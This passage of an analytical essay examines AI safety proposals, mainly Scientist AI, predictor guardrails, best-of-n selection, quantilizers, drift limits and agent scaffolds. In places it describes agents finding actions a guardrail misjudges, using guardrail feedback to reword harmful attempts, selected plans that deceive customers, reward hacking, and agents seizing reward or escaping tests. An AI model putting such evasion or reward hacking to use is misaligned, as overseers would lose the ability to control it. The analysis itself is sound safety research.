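Wiblin pointed out that critics had used almost the same idea against Scientist AI, arguing that a predictor without goals offers little protection if anyone can turn it into an agent by asking which action would achieve a goal. Bengio agreed that his agent would work roughly this way, but said that it would keep the safety properties. His reply addresses whether a careful developer could build a safe agent, but not the worry that a careless one could ask the predictor only about the user's goal.

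Bengio sees a danger, even for a careful developer, in training the part that chooses actions separately from the guardrail. If that part is much more capable than the guardrail, it may find actions that the guardrail wrongly considers safe, much as people find prompts that get around a chatbot's restrictions. One of his answers is that the predictor should also estimate how reliable each of its probabilities is, so that the system can reject an action when the probability is unreliable. This doesn't help when the predictor is confidently wrong. Bengio and colleagues argue that, as training continues, confident errors become rare on the questions the system actually receives. But an agent that searches for actions the guardrail will approve changes what those questions are, and it may seek out the rare errors.

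The guarantee for agents was still a research goal that summer. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement that accompanied the theorem, lists agentic extensions among its current research, and the theorem paper leaves their design out of scope. The paper allows the scaffold to search databases or run programs when this improves the current answer, but warns that training the predictor on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressure towards goals that the design is meant to remove. Bengio's agent would need some modified training, so whether the guarantee still holds depends on what that training rewards.

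### Objections about usefulness and timing

A forum post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, objects that the system could be dangerous even if nobody builds it into an agent. Asked how to cure cancer, it might list steps that include building an agent to do the research. In LawZero's design, the generator could well propose such a plan, and the guardrail would then have to flag the agent as a hazard. This requires predicting the behaviour of a system that doesn't exist yet, so the guardrail's estimate could be very uncertain. Bengio and colleagues would have the system withhold the answer in such cases.

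The post also argues that a system cannot learn what causes what without acting, because observations alone don't distinguish causation from correlation, as with the thank-you notes that went only to loyal customers. But if staff had once sent notes to customers chosen at random, a model could learn the notes' effect from those records without sending anything itself. Scientist AI's data would include many experiments that people have run. The system could not choose the next experiment, however, and Fornasiere and colleagues accept this. When two theories fit the evidence equally well, their system averages over both and doesn't look for a test to separate them.

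This could make Scientist AI less useful than its competitors. Bengio and colleagues reply that people or the scaffold can gather information under explicit rules while the predictor stays neutral. Bengio also thinks that training a system to find out what is true might make it more capable. In the interview, Wiblin doubted this because, if it were true, companies would have reason to invest in the approach. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to their current methods.

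Critics also argue that the project may finish too late to matter. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a model as large as those of the leading companies would cost billions. Bengio replied that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable, and that nobody should rely on a single approach when so much is at stake. This is a good reason to fund the work, but it doesn't make the work likely to finish in time. His most immediate use for the predictor needs less money and doesn't require companies to abandon their present models.

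### Checking another agent's actions

A predictor can also act as a guardrail that lowers the risk of an agent built by someone else. To block a harmful action, the guardrail only has to predict that the action would cause harm, so it needs no plan of its own. In the email program, it would read the winning draft just before the `send` command, estimate the chance that the draft deceives the customer, and reject the false warning.

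In *SAFEPRED*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested a guardrail of this kind on agents that operate a computer. In their motivating example, an agent setting up a Python project changes the operating system's own version of Python. The project then runs, so a guardrail that checks only immediate effects would probably approve the change. Later, software that needs the old version fails, and the owner may have to reinstall the operating system.

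SafePred uses an ordinary language model as its predictor. The model first turns written safety policies into a list of rules. For each action the agent proposes, the model predicts what the screen will show next and how the action will affect the task in the longer run, including any obstacle that can't be undone. It then lists the rules these results would break, and a simple formula converts the violations into a risk score. The agent may choose only among actions with a score at or below a threshold. If no action qualifies, SafePred sends the agent an explanation of the risk, and the agent revises its plan and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

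Chen and colleagues report safety performance of over 97.6% on two benchmarks: OS-Harm, which covers the agent's own misbehaviour and malicious instructions hidden in what it reads, and WASP, which tests such hidden instructions on websites. On WASP, agents with SafePred did up to 21.4% better at their tasks than agents with guardrails that judge only the present situation. A guardrail therefore need not make an agent less useful if it helps the agent find a safer way to do the job. But Chen and colleagues class every attack in WASP as a short-term risk, so this comparison is little evidence of whether the long-range forecasts help. They also trained a much smaller guardrail model on 1,500 examples from larger models and report that it was about as safe as DeepSeek-V3.2, a large general-purpose model. The examples came from OS-Harm, so good results on that benchmark may not carry over to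 unfamiliar tasks.

The tests also assume that the agent is not malicious. In them, harm comes from outside attackers or from the agent's poor reasoning, so the agent has no reason to deceive the guardrail. An agent with a harmful aim could use SafePred's explanations to learn how to describe its next attempt. LawZero's theorem offers no assurance here, because SafePred's predictor is a language model trained in the usual way. Bengio hopes to replace such predictors with one that has no goals and can report its uncertainty. That guardrail would have no motive to let a harmful action through, though a clever agent might still find a harmful action that the guardrail misjudges.

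## How selecting among predictions adds risk

LawZero says a chess engine has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, while an ordinary classifier has none. One critic of Scientist AI objected that this difference can be a matter of labels. A developer could train a model that only classifies chess moves by quality. If someone then plays its top-rated move each turn, the classifier becomes a chess player without any change to the model.

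Defenders of the proposal can reply that people are free not to play the moves. But people who do play them change which of the model's outputs matter. If the model greatly overrates one move in a million, a commentator who uses it to discuss ordinary games will probably never notice. A player who always looks for the highest rating is much more likely to find that move.

### The best of n plans

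The simplest planner draws several candidate plans from a predictor, scores them and carries out the one with the highest score. Researchers call this best-of-n sampling. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a simple, popular and effective way to improve a language model's answers.

Suppose a fraction $p$ of the predictor's plans is harmful. The chosen plan can be harmful only if at least one of the $n$ candidates is. Each candidate is harmless with probability $1-p$, so if the draws are independent, all of them are harmless with probability $(1-p)^n$. Therefore

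$$\Pr(\text{chosen plan is harmful})\;\le\;1-(1-p)^n\;\le\;np$$

If one plan in a million is harmful and the planner draws 1,000, the middle expression is 0.0009995 and $np$ is 0.001. Selection can therefore raise the chance of harm from one in a million to at most about one in a thousand.

The base rate $p$ comes from the predictor and the multiplier $n$ from the planner. Improving the predictor so that $p$ falls to a tenth lowers the limit as much as drawing a tenth as many plans. But $p$ also depends on the prompt, so a scaffold whose prompt calls for results by any means can raise $p$ without changing the model.

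### Choosing at every step

Many planners choose one step at a time. A planner that picks the best of $n$ options at each step can make any one option up to $n$ times as likely, and a particular sequence of $k$ options up to $n^k$ times as likely. With ten options at each of six steps, that is a factor of up to a million. If the predictor produces one harmful plan in a million, the upper bound on the planner's chance of choosing a harmful plan is then 100%, so the bound gives no assurance of safety.

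The true probability is lower, but it can still be large. Suppose the harmful plan consists of six unusual choices, each of which the predictor proposes one time in ten, and the planner samples ten options at each step. If the unusual choice always scores highest, the planner takes it whenever it appears among the ten, which happens 65% of the time. The planner then completes the harmful plan with probability $0.65^6$, or about 7.6%, after looking at only 60 options. If it had drawn 60 complete plans instead, the probability would have been at most 60 in a million.

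Beirami and colleagues cite a method that selects block by block as the model writes, and generally achieves a similar trade-off between score and drift from the model with a tenth as many candidates. Needing fewer candidates can also help a planner find harmful plans. However, if the harm takes only one bad step, selection multiplies the probability of that step by at most ten. The larger multiplier also requires a score that favours each of the six choices before the plan has achieved its result, so the scorer has to look ahead, as a chess engine does.

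### When harmful plans score well

Beirami and colleagues give an exact formula for how often best-of-n returns a particular output. It is the chance that no candidate scores higher than that output, minus the chance that every candidate scores lower. For a rare kind of plan that outscores a share $F$ of everything the predictor produces, selection multiplies its frequency by about $nF^{n-1}$. With 1,000 candidates, the results are:

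| Share of plans that the harmful ones outscore | How often the planner chooses them, compared with the predictor's base rate |
|---|---|
| 99% | About 23 times less often |
| 99.3% | About as often |
| 99.9% | About 370 times as often |
| All harmless plans | About 1,000 times as often |

Selection therefore makes the system safer if harmful plans score well but not highest, because the planner nearly always picks a better-scoring plan instead. The risk added by selection comes close to its limit only if harmful plans score at the very top.

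This can happen because harm actually serves the goal. The email program selects the false warning about the customer's files because it brings in more renewals than any honest draft. If the model writes one such warning in every 1,000 drafts, a program that compares 20 drafts sends one 2% of the time, and a program that compares 1,000 sends one 63% of the time.

A planner can also choose a harmful plan because the scorer overrates it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model answer school mathematics problems and used a second model to score the answers. As the number of candidates grew, the accuracy of the chosen answers peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. On harder reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The experiment did not test dangerous plans, but a scorer could overrate them in the same way.

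Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that the quality of answers chosen by best-of-n can fall once $n$ passes a critical value. A scorer can be accurate on the answers a model usually gives and still make large errors on rare ones, and a larger sample contains more rare ones. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the "hacking threshold" and shows that under certain conditions there is at most one. A developer can't locate it from the scores alone, because the winning score keeps rising after quality has begun to fall.

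Yu and colleagues reduce the problem by penalising unfamiliar answers. They train a small network to reproduce some of the scorer's internal features on typical answers, then subtract its error from the score. The error tends to be larger on answers unlike those the network has seen. With this penalty, accuracy on the school problems was 81.1% at 512 candidates. On the harder tasks, choosing by the combined score gave 11.0% accuracy, while ignoring the original scorer and choosing the most typical answer gave 22.1%. The penalty measures how unfamiliar an answer is, not whether it is deceptive, so it would stop the false warning only if such warnings were unusual.

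A guardrail, such as the one that *AI Safety* (2026) proposes to build from Scientist AI's predictor, can remove harmful plans before the planner chooses. One that catches 99% of them would lower $p$ from one in a million to one in 100 million, and the limit for 1,000 candidates to one in 100,000. The limit would still rise in proportion to the number of candidates.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits the factor by which selection can increase a rare plan's probability. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute). According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions, weighted for example by how likely a person is to take them, and ranks the actions by expected result. It then picks at random from the top few per cent instead of choosing the single best one.

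A quantilizer that uses the top fraction $q$ of the original distribution makes each action at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was in that distribution. If it keeps the top 1%, for example, it scales up the remaining probabilities a hundredfold so that they add up to 100%. A harmful action that originally had a probability of one in a million then has a probability of at most one in 10,000. The same bound applies to average harm. If the original actions cause $1 of unmeasured harm on average, the quantilizer's actions cause at most $100 on average.

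*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares selecting among predictions to picking from a heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, but a strong optimiser might end up choosing only among bad apples.

Best-of-100 and a quantilizer using the top 1% can both raise expected harm to at most 100 times its original level. On average, the quantilizer's choice outscores 99.5% of the original actions, compared with 99.0% for best-of-100. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm has a higher average score than quantilization.

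The cap also limits how often the planner chooses rare good plans. If people would think of a certain cure for a disease one time in a billion, a quantilizer using the top 1% would choose it at most one time in 10 million. To raise that chance, the developer has to lower $q$, which raises the limit on harm by the same factor. *Embedded Agency* cautions that lowering $q$ may seem to improve performance as the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

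*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one of them, a pinball game, an optimiser could score highly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. Ordinary optimisers exploited the flawed score in all three tasks, and quantilizers did better by the designer's real standard. But imitating the human players worked somewhat better than quantilizing in two of the three tasks, including pinball, the only one where Taylor's guarantee applied. Quantilization did substantially better than imitation only in the hopping-robot task, and only when it used the top 1% of demonstrations.

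Carey also shows that the guarantee fails if there is no limit to how much the score can underrate an action. A few hugely beneficial human actions could then make the average unmeasured harm look small, even if the actions in the top 1% were terrible.

Repeated choices also weaken the cap. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% at each of six steps can again multiply the probability of a plan by a million, and Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The developer can avoid this by applying the cap once to a complete policy (a rule for what to do in every situation), but this requires a distribution over whole policies. In a discussion in Forethought's newsletter, a researcher who co-wrote a related proposal calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

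Random choice can help even in a long task. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that picks at random among situations that display a high reward and then stays there. If 100 situations display a reward of 0.9 but the real reward in five of them is zero, the agent gets 0.855 on average. A maximiser could settle permanently in one of those five and get nothing. The advantage of random choice shrinks as more of the high displays are faulty.

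### Staying close to a predictor of trusted people

Quantilization needs a distribution of safe actions, and an obvious source is a predictor trained on the behaviour of people its developers trust. Similarly, when developers use reinforcement learning to improve a language model, they usually penalise it for drifting from the original predictor.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model has drifted from the old one. For each action the new model takes, it uses the logarithm of how much more likely the new model was than the old one to take that action, and it averages these values. An agent that always takes an action to which the predictor gave a probability of one in 1,000 has a divergence of $\ln 1{,}000$, or about 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Beirami and colleagues prove an upper limit on the divergence of best-of-$n$, which is about 5.9 nats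 for best-of-1,000.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that limiting how far a capable optimiser drifts from a predictor of human behaviour may not keep it safe. Even if people would never do something, a predictor based only on observations of them can't rule it out. In an unfamiliar situation, the predictor has to assign some probability to such behaviour, and the optimiser can seek it out.

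Their theorem uses an idealised Bayesian predictor like AIXI's, in which each explanation is a program and shorter programs get more weight. Take any explanation of how trusted people act. Another program can make exactly the same predictions until some event $E$ happens for the first time, and from then on predict actions that pursue a goal $U$ almost perfectly. Until $E$ happens, no data can distinguish the two. The second program is longer by at most

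$$\Delta = K(U)+K(E)+K(v\xi)+d$$

bits. Here $K(U)$ and $K(E)$ are the lengths of the shortest programs that describe the goal and the event. $K(v\xi)$ is the length needed to specify a number used in the search for a good policy, and $d$ is a small constant. The predictor must give the second program at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first.

If $\Delta$ is 20 bits, this is about one part in a million. An agent can wait for $E$ and then behave as the second program predicts, which adds about 14 nats to its drift from the predictor. The drift grows very little after that, however long the agent continues, because the predictor soon assigns high probability to the new behaviour. By the theorem, such a policy always exists, and its drift is at most proportional to $\Delta$. If nearly maximal reward requires something catastrophic, such as taking control of the reward from people,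 a loose limit on drift permits it.

More training data helps very little. It rules out events that have already happened, but as data accumulates, the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous training datasets.

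In one experiment, an agent learned to write a teacher's side of a conversation, while the language model Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent earned more reward the more positive an automatic scorer rated the student's replies, but its total divergence from Mixtral over the conversation was limited. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the scorer gave each empty reply 0.5 out of 1. The agent used much of its limit to establish the silence, after which staying silent added little divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, it moved towards the same behaviour with moderate success.

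A drift of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student in this way, so the agent probably drifted further from real teachers than from the predictor. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original predictor's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. The effect was no weaker in longer conversations, which suggests that developers should limit the total drift instead of the average drift per word.

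The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence was simple and earned a high reward, but the high reward wasn't what made it simple, so the result doesn't confirm that nearly optimal behaviour tends to be simple. Mixtral is also far from an ideal Bayesian predictor, and rude silence is much less serious than a catastrophe. The theorem proves that a dangerous policy exists within the limit, but not that training will find it.

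The theorem also doesn't apply directly to Scientist AI, which isn't meant as a model of behaviour for an agent to stay close to. But an agent could run into the same problem if it asked Scientist AI what a careful employee would do, then searched for high-scoring actions among those given a small but nonzero probability.

Cohen and colleagues propose starting from a more cautious predictor. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of how trusted people act and gives each action the lowest probability that any explanation assigns. If one explanation puts the chance that these people would delete a customer's files at zero and another puts it at one in 1,000, the predictor uses zero. With high probability, the set includes the true explanation, so staying close to this predictor is at least as strict as staying close to the people themselves. When the explanations disagree, the probabilities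 add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent has to ask for help. These requests become rarer over time, but nobody yet has a practical way to build such a predictor. The agent would also miss good actions that people might never take.

### A plan to build an agent

When a planner only displays the plan it selects, a person still decides whether to carry it out. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that the plan itself may remove this protection. A good plan uses its owner's resources effectively, and the AI system is one of those resources. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to turn the system into an agent that pursues the goal. This need not be explicit in the plan, which could be a complicated arrangement that has this effect, or one in which people consult the tool constantly and always do as it suggests.

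The argument requires only that a plan to build an agent is among the candidates and gets the highest score. Despite the title, the tool doesn't have to want anything. One commenter objected that Google Maps, asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells, doesn't give directions to Timbuktu. The objection holds for Google Maps because its candidates are all routes and none is a plan to build an agent, but a language model can write plans of any kind.

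Another objection was that a tool does nothing by default, and that someone can tell it to complete a finite task and stop. Armstrong's side replied that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop can still suggest one that turns the tool into an agent. However, a person has to carry out that plan, and can refuse if its effect is clear. The danger is greater when the plan is too complicated to check, or when each small extension seems reasonable on its own.

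Some commenters thought the scenario was too vague to be useful, because nobody had defined when a tool becomes an agent and future tools might develop gradually from earlier tools that had not become agents. The reply was that the distinction is clear at the extremes. In a toy example with one tool and one agent, the tool's top-ranked plan is to become the agent, but it would take much longer to work out how far this generalises to real systems.

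A quantilizer offers some protection here because, as MIRI notes, it will rarely hand decisions to a maximiser if its distribution gives that plan a low probability. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own cap in any new agent it builds. And since many organisations now build agents, a predictor trained on what people do would no longer give the plan a low probability.

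## Building an agent around a predictor, and what it costs

Most agents built on language models don't score a list of complete plans and choose the best. Their scaffold asks the model for one step, carries it out, shows the model the result and asks again:

```
context = [goal, list_of_tools, worked_examples]
for step in range(step_limit):
    reply = model(context)
    action = parse(reply)
    if action == "finish":
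        break
    result = execute(action)
    context = context + [reply, result]
```

Here `parse` finds the command in the model's reply, and `execute` runs it. The planner is mostly inside the model, which selects each action by writing what should come next in a record of someone working towards the goal.

Each tool is an affordance, and adding one usually takes a short function and a sentence of instructions for the model on how to call it. The agent needs memory because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The scaffold saves notes to a file and later puts the relevant ones back into the context. A sub-agent is another copy of the loop, with its own goal and a fresh context, that returns only its result. Reid and colleagues report that commercial coding agents already split jobs among parallel workers this way, but that organisations rarely connect agents deliberately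 in other kinds of work.

### ReAct

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) described an early version of this loop in *ReAct*. They used PaLM-540B, a large Google language model, without changing its parameters. The prompt contained one to six examples in which a person had solved a similar task and written down their thoughts, their actions and the results. At each step the model could write a thought or an action, and the software executed the actions. A thought $\hat{a}_t$ changes the context from $c_t$ to $(c_t,\hat{a}_t)$ but does not affect the outside world.

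One of their tests was ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, such as examining a sheet of paper under a desk lamp. A task can take more than 50 steps. The agent completed 71% of 134 unfamiliar games with the best of six prompts and averaged 57% across all six. Without thoughts, it completed 45% with the best prompt. An earlier system, trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task, completed 37%.

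In WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, the agent bought an item that met every requirement 40% of the time, compared with about 29% for systems trained for the task and 59.6% for human experts. The loop didn't help on questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The agent answered 27.4% of these correctly, while the same model reasoning without tools answered 29.4%. When Yao and colleagues examined a sample of the agent's failures, they attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, which included getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

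### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and programmers began building programs around it almost at once. The AutoGPT repository on the code-sharing site GitHub dates from 16 March, according to ecosyste.ms' *AutoGPT* page, which copies GitHub's data. By September 2024, 166,200 GitHub users had starred it, which indicates interest but not regular use. Its developer, Significant Gravitas, claimed in the description accompanying the code that *Auto-GPT* could "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set".

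The venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima shared a similar agent on 28 March. It kept a to-do list and called the model to carry out the top task, add new tasks and reorder the rest. His pared-down version, *BabyAGI*, had 105 lines of code.

These agents attracted far more attention than their results justified. *GAIA* (Mialon et al., 2023) tested AutoGPT on 466 questions that are simple for people but require several steps, such as finding the enrolment figure for a particular clinical trial. Level 1 questions need at most about five steps, and Level 3 questions can need any number.

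| Percentage of correct answers | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 |
| AutoGPT running GPT-4 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-4 with tools chosen by a person | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 |
| People | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 |

Overall, AutoGPT answered about 4.7% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 alone about 4.2%. AutoGPT took 7.6 minutes on a Level 1 question, while GPT-4 alone took 11 seconds. GPT-4 did much better when a person chose its tools, so a lack of tools can't fully explain AutoGPT's low scores. Mialon and colleagues suspected that the way AutoGPT prompted GPT-4 lowered its scores.

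Small error rates also compound over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a 50-step task with probability $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. An agent can sometimes notice a mistake and correct it, but AutoGPT relied on GPT-4 to check GPT-4's own work.

Limited memory made matters worse. The standard version of GPT-4 could read about 8,000 tokens (pieces of words) at once. If each step added 500 tokens, the context was full after 16 steps. The scaffold then had to leave things out, and without a record of what it had tried, the agent could try it again. Repeating steps was also expensive, because the scaffold sent the whole context to the model at every step. At OpenAI's price of $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of input, an agent that went in circles for 50 steps would cost about $10.

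### From a hundred lines of code to OpenClaw

Later scaffolds could work better without being more elaborate. In June 2025, researchers from Princeton and Stanford who had built a larger coding agent, SWE-agent, created *mini-swe-agent*. It has about 100 lines of code for the agent and another 100 for everything around it. Its developers list Meta, NVIDIA and IBM among its users.

They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source software for an agent to repair. They reported a score of 68% in September 2025 and later 74% using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. These scores probably overstate the agent's skill, because an audit OpenAI released in February 2026 found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Even so, a scaffold about as simple as BabyAGI was now doing useful work, which suggests that simplicity hadn't been the main obstacle in 2023.

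Connecting agents to other software became easier too. In November 2024, the AI company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for describing tools and data to a model. Connecting ten agents to twenty services could require 200 separate adapters. A shared standard reduces that to 30, one for each agent and each service. The protocol greatly reduces the work of giving a predictor new affordances, though it doesn't make the predictor itself more capable.

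OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread among consumers in early 2026, combined these pieces for people who don't write software. Reid and colleagues describe it as designed to pursue open-ended requests with a high degree of autonomy. Someone at home can install such an agent without the risk department approval that an employee might need to use it at work. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted were more careful, mostly using agents internally, where staff or automatic tests could check the results, or giving customer-facing agents narrow procedures to follow.

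### Comparing the costs

A competent programmer could write something like BabyAGI in a day or two, which at $1,000 a day would cost at most $2,000. In the discussion of Scientist AI's prospects, Wiblin put the cost of a model as large as the leading companies' in the billions of dollars, and training one takes months. A $2 billion model would cost a million times as much as the BabyAGI-like program. Commercial scaffolds are much larger than BabyAGI, but a team of 20 programmers working for a year would still cost only a small fraction of the model's cost.

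A builder who rents a model from its developer avoids the cost of training and pays mainly to run it. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that compares agents under common conditions, reports the cost of running agents on 165 of the GAIA questions. An agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 64.8% correctly for $666, or about $4 a question. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same scaffold answered 64.2% correctly for $122, or 74 cents a question. These sums are trivial for one person with one task, but they could limit someone who wanted to run a million agents.

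Additions that need little or no further training can also improve a system as much as a large increase in the original training would. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques such as better prompts, tools, scaffolds and choosing among several answers, and estimates how much more computation developers would have needed in the original training to get the same improvement. For most of the techniques, they would have needed more than five times as much, and for some more than twenty times. Where a technique required further training, it typically used less than 1% of the computation of the original run.

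The review took these figures from published benchmark results, not new experiments, and each applies to the kind of task the technique was meant to help with. A web browser may help as much as a twentyfold increase in training when the task is looking up facts, but not help with algebra. The review also dates from the period when AutoGPT was failing most GAIA tasks. It shows that additions could improve a model cheaply, but not that they could turn a model of that time into a reliable agent.

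### Predictors without agent training

The comparison above gives the cost of a scaffold, not of a competent agent. Reid and colleagues call a scaffold necessary but not sufficient, because the model must also be good at pursuing goals over many steps. If that skill comes only from special training, a pure predictor in a loop might be fairly harmless. That would weaken the common argument that the risk lies in the predictor because scaffolds are cheap and somebody will add one to any sufficiently capable predictor.

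Training a model to predict can give it some ability to act. The ReAct experiments are among the best evidence for this, because PaLM-540B had learned only to predict text. When run in a loop and given a few examples, it could finish most of the household tasks and two-fifths of the shopping tasks.

Researchers dispute how much ReAct prompting helps. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the method's success on tasks like ALFWorld to examples that closely resembled the test task, not to the alternation of thoughts and actions. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms reduced performance. If this is right, the people who wrote the examples did part of the planning. A predictor that can copy a plan for heating a mug may be unable to work out how to rob a bank if nobody has supplied an example.

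In *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, Yang, Yue and He (2023) tested different models in the same loop. None of these models was a pure predictor, because their developers had trained them to hold conversations, but they came before developers invested heavily in training models as agents.

| Model in the AutoGPT loop | Successful purchases in WebShop | Completed games in ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
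| Vicuna | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 7.5% |
| Claude | 14% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4 | 24% | 48.5% |

Vicuna, a small open-weight model, failed completely because it couldn't write its commands in the required format. GPT-4 completed about six times as many ALFWorld games as GPT-3.5 in the same loop. In the shopping test, which had only 50 tasks, GPT-4 led by five or six purchases. Yang and colleagues also report that performance was poor when the prompt only described the tools and improved markedly once it included a few examples of their use.

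In 2023, an ordinary chat model in a simple loop was a poor agent, but a better model made a much better one. The early failures may have occurred because the predictors were too weak or because they had too little training in acting. Yao and colleagues' results with smaller versions of PaLM support the second explanation at least in part. With only a few examples in the prompt, the ReAct method did worse than three simpler methods on these models. After further training on 3,000 records of successful runs of the loop, it did best of the four. The 8-billion-parameter model trained this way beat every prompting method on a model almost eight times its size.

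In that training, the model only imitated records for one kind of question. The loop generated the records, so people didn't have to write them. The training was tiny compared with the model's original training. The reinforcement learning that companies now use to produce agents is a much larger effort, and a later section examines what it adds. Still, the ReAct result shows that anyone with the model's parameters and a modest budget can do some agent training.

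This supports a weaker version of the inference. If a loop and some inexpensive training would make a predictor dangerous, the predictor is still the hardest part to obtain, even though a loop alone may not be enough. It doesn't follow that the predictor supplies the harmful aim, and someone who builds an agent to empty bank accounts still needs a way to access them.

### When anyone can download the predictor

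A company that rents out its model can watch for dangerous uses, close accounts and refuse to let customers train the model. Nobody can do any of this for an open-weight model running on the user's own computers. The scarcity of the predictor therefore protects the public only until someone releases the weights of an equally capable one.

In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If these gaps persist, a safeguard that works only while a company controls access to its model will keep a given level of ability from becoming widely available for about half a year.

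The gap may be longer in practice for agents. A good score on a set of questions doesn't guarantee reliable work over hundreds of steps, and a large model needs expensive hardware to run at a useful speed. But if a developer publishes a model already trained to act, the user doesn't have to do that training and needs only the loop, which many people have published.

### The overhang argument

Some people concerned about AI risk think that restricting agents while letting predictors improve could make matters worse, even if agents are the dangerous part. Suppose that for five years companies sell only systems that answer questions. The systems get much better at forecasting, programming and writing plans, but nobody lets them act. Then a company or an amateur with a downloaded model builds the first serious agent, and it has all the abilities gained over those five years. The unused ability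 that built up is called an overhang.

The change could be sudden because small gains in accuracy per step can greatly raise an agent's chance of finishing a long task. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right finishes about 8% of 50-step tasks. At 99% it finishes 61%, and at 99.9% it finishes 95%. If people build agents all along, they see the weak ones fail and have time to adapt their laws, security and habits as the agents improve. Otherwise, the first agent they encounter may already succeed almost every time.

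Supporters also argue that if companies spend billions on predictors and very little on agents, many easy improvements to agents will remain undiscovered until investment surges, when researchers will find them quickly. Working on agents today would leave fewer to find later. Suppose this work brings capable agents a day closer now but slows later progress by half a day. This is worthwhile only if a day of preparation is worth more than twice as much later as it is now. Supporters think it could be, because researchers will have more dangerous systems to study and governments will take the problem more seriously.

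Some supporters add that agents made by wrapping a predictor in a scaffold are comparatively safe. Their intermediate steps are in ordinary language, so people can read them and intervene, and a better scaffold lets a weaker model do the same job. Critics reply that companies will also train models on whole tasks and reward success, which encourages the models to plan internally, where people can't read the plans. Early work on scaffolds would then attract investment in agents without making the eventual agents' reasoning any easier to read.

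Another objection is that the overhang may be small. In spring 2023, thousands of people ran GPT-4 in a loop to draw out abilities it wasn't using, and they mostly found few. If competence requires a lot of agent training, a ban on both that training and deployment would leave no model that needed only a scaffold to become a competent agent. Someone who broke the ban would have to do the training first, which takes time and might attract notice. The ReAct results suggest that this delay could be short for simple tasks, but they provide little evidence about difficult ones.

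Developers could also learn how large the overhang is without selling agents to the public. They could build agents in isolated test environments, give them the best scaffolds and training available, and publish what the agents could do. This would give governments much of the warning they would have got from weak agents in everyday use. Governments would not learn how millions of people use or misuse agents, and the tests might be dangerous if an agent escaped.

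The argument applies most directly to proposals like Scientist AI. An honest, extremely capable predictor that nobody had yet built into an agent would be close to the largest possible overhang. LawZero's plan to restrict access would help only as long as nobody leaked or reproduced the predictor.

Companies now commonly build agents around ordinary language models, but they still limit the agents' affordances. Many of the customer-service agents that Reid and colleagues describe are allowed only to look up an answer in approved documents or refuse, although the models inside them can probably do much more. A company could remove such limits in an afternoon, without further training.

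## How much of an agent's ability comes from the model

A scaffold costs little compared with a model, but it could still supply much of an agent's ability. Researchers can find out how much by changing either the scaffold or the model while keeping the other fixed. They should also run the same agent twice, because it may repair a program on one run and fail at the same repair on the next.

### One model in several scaffolds

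ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, gets no instructions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for a level is the square of the player's efficiency relative to a human baseline, up to a cap. A system that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25%.

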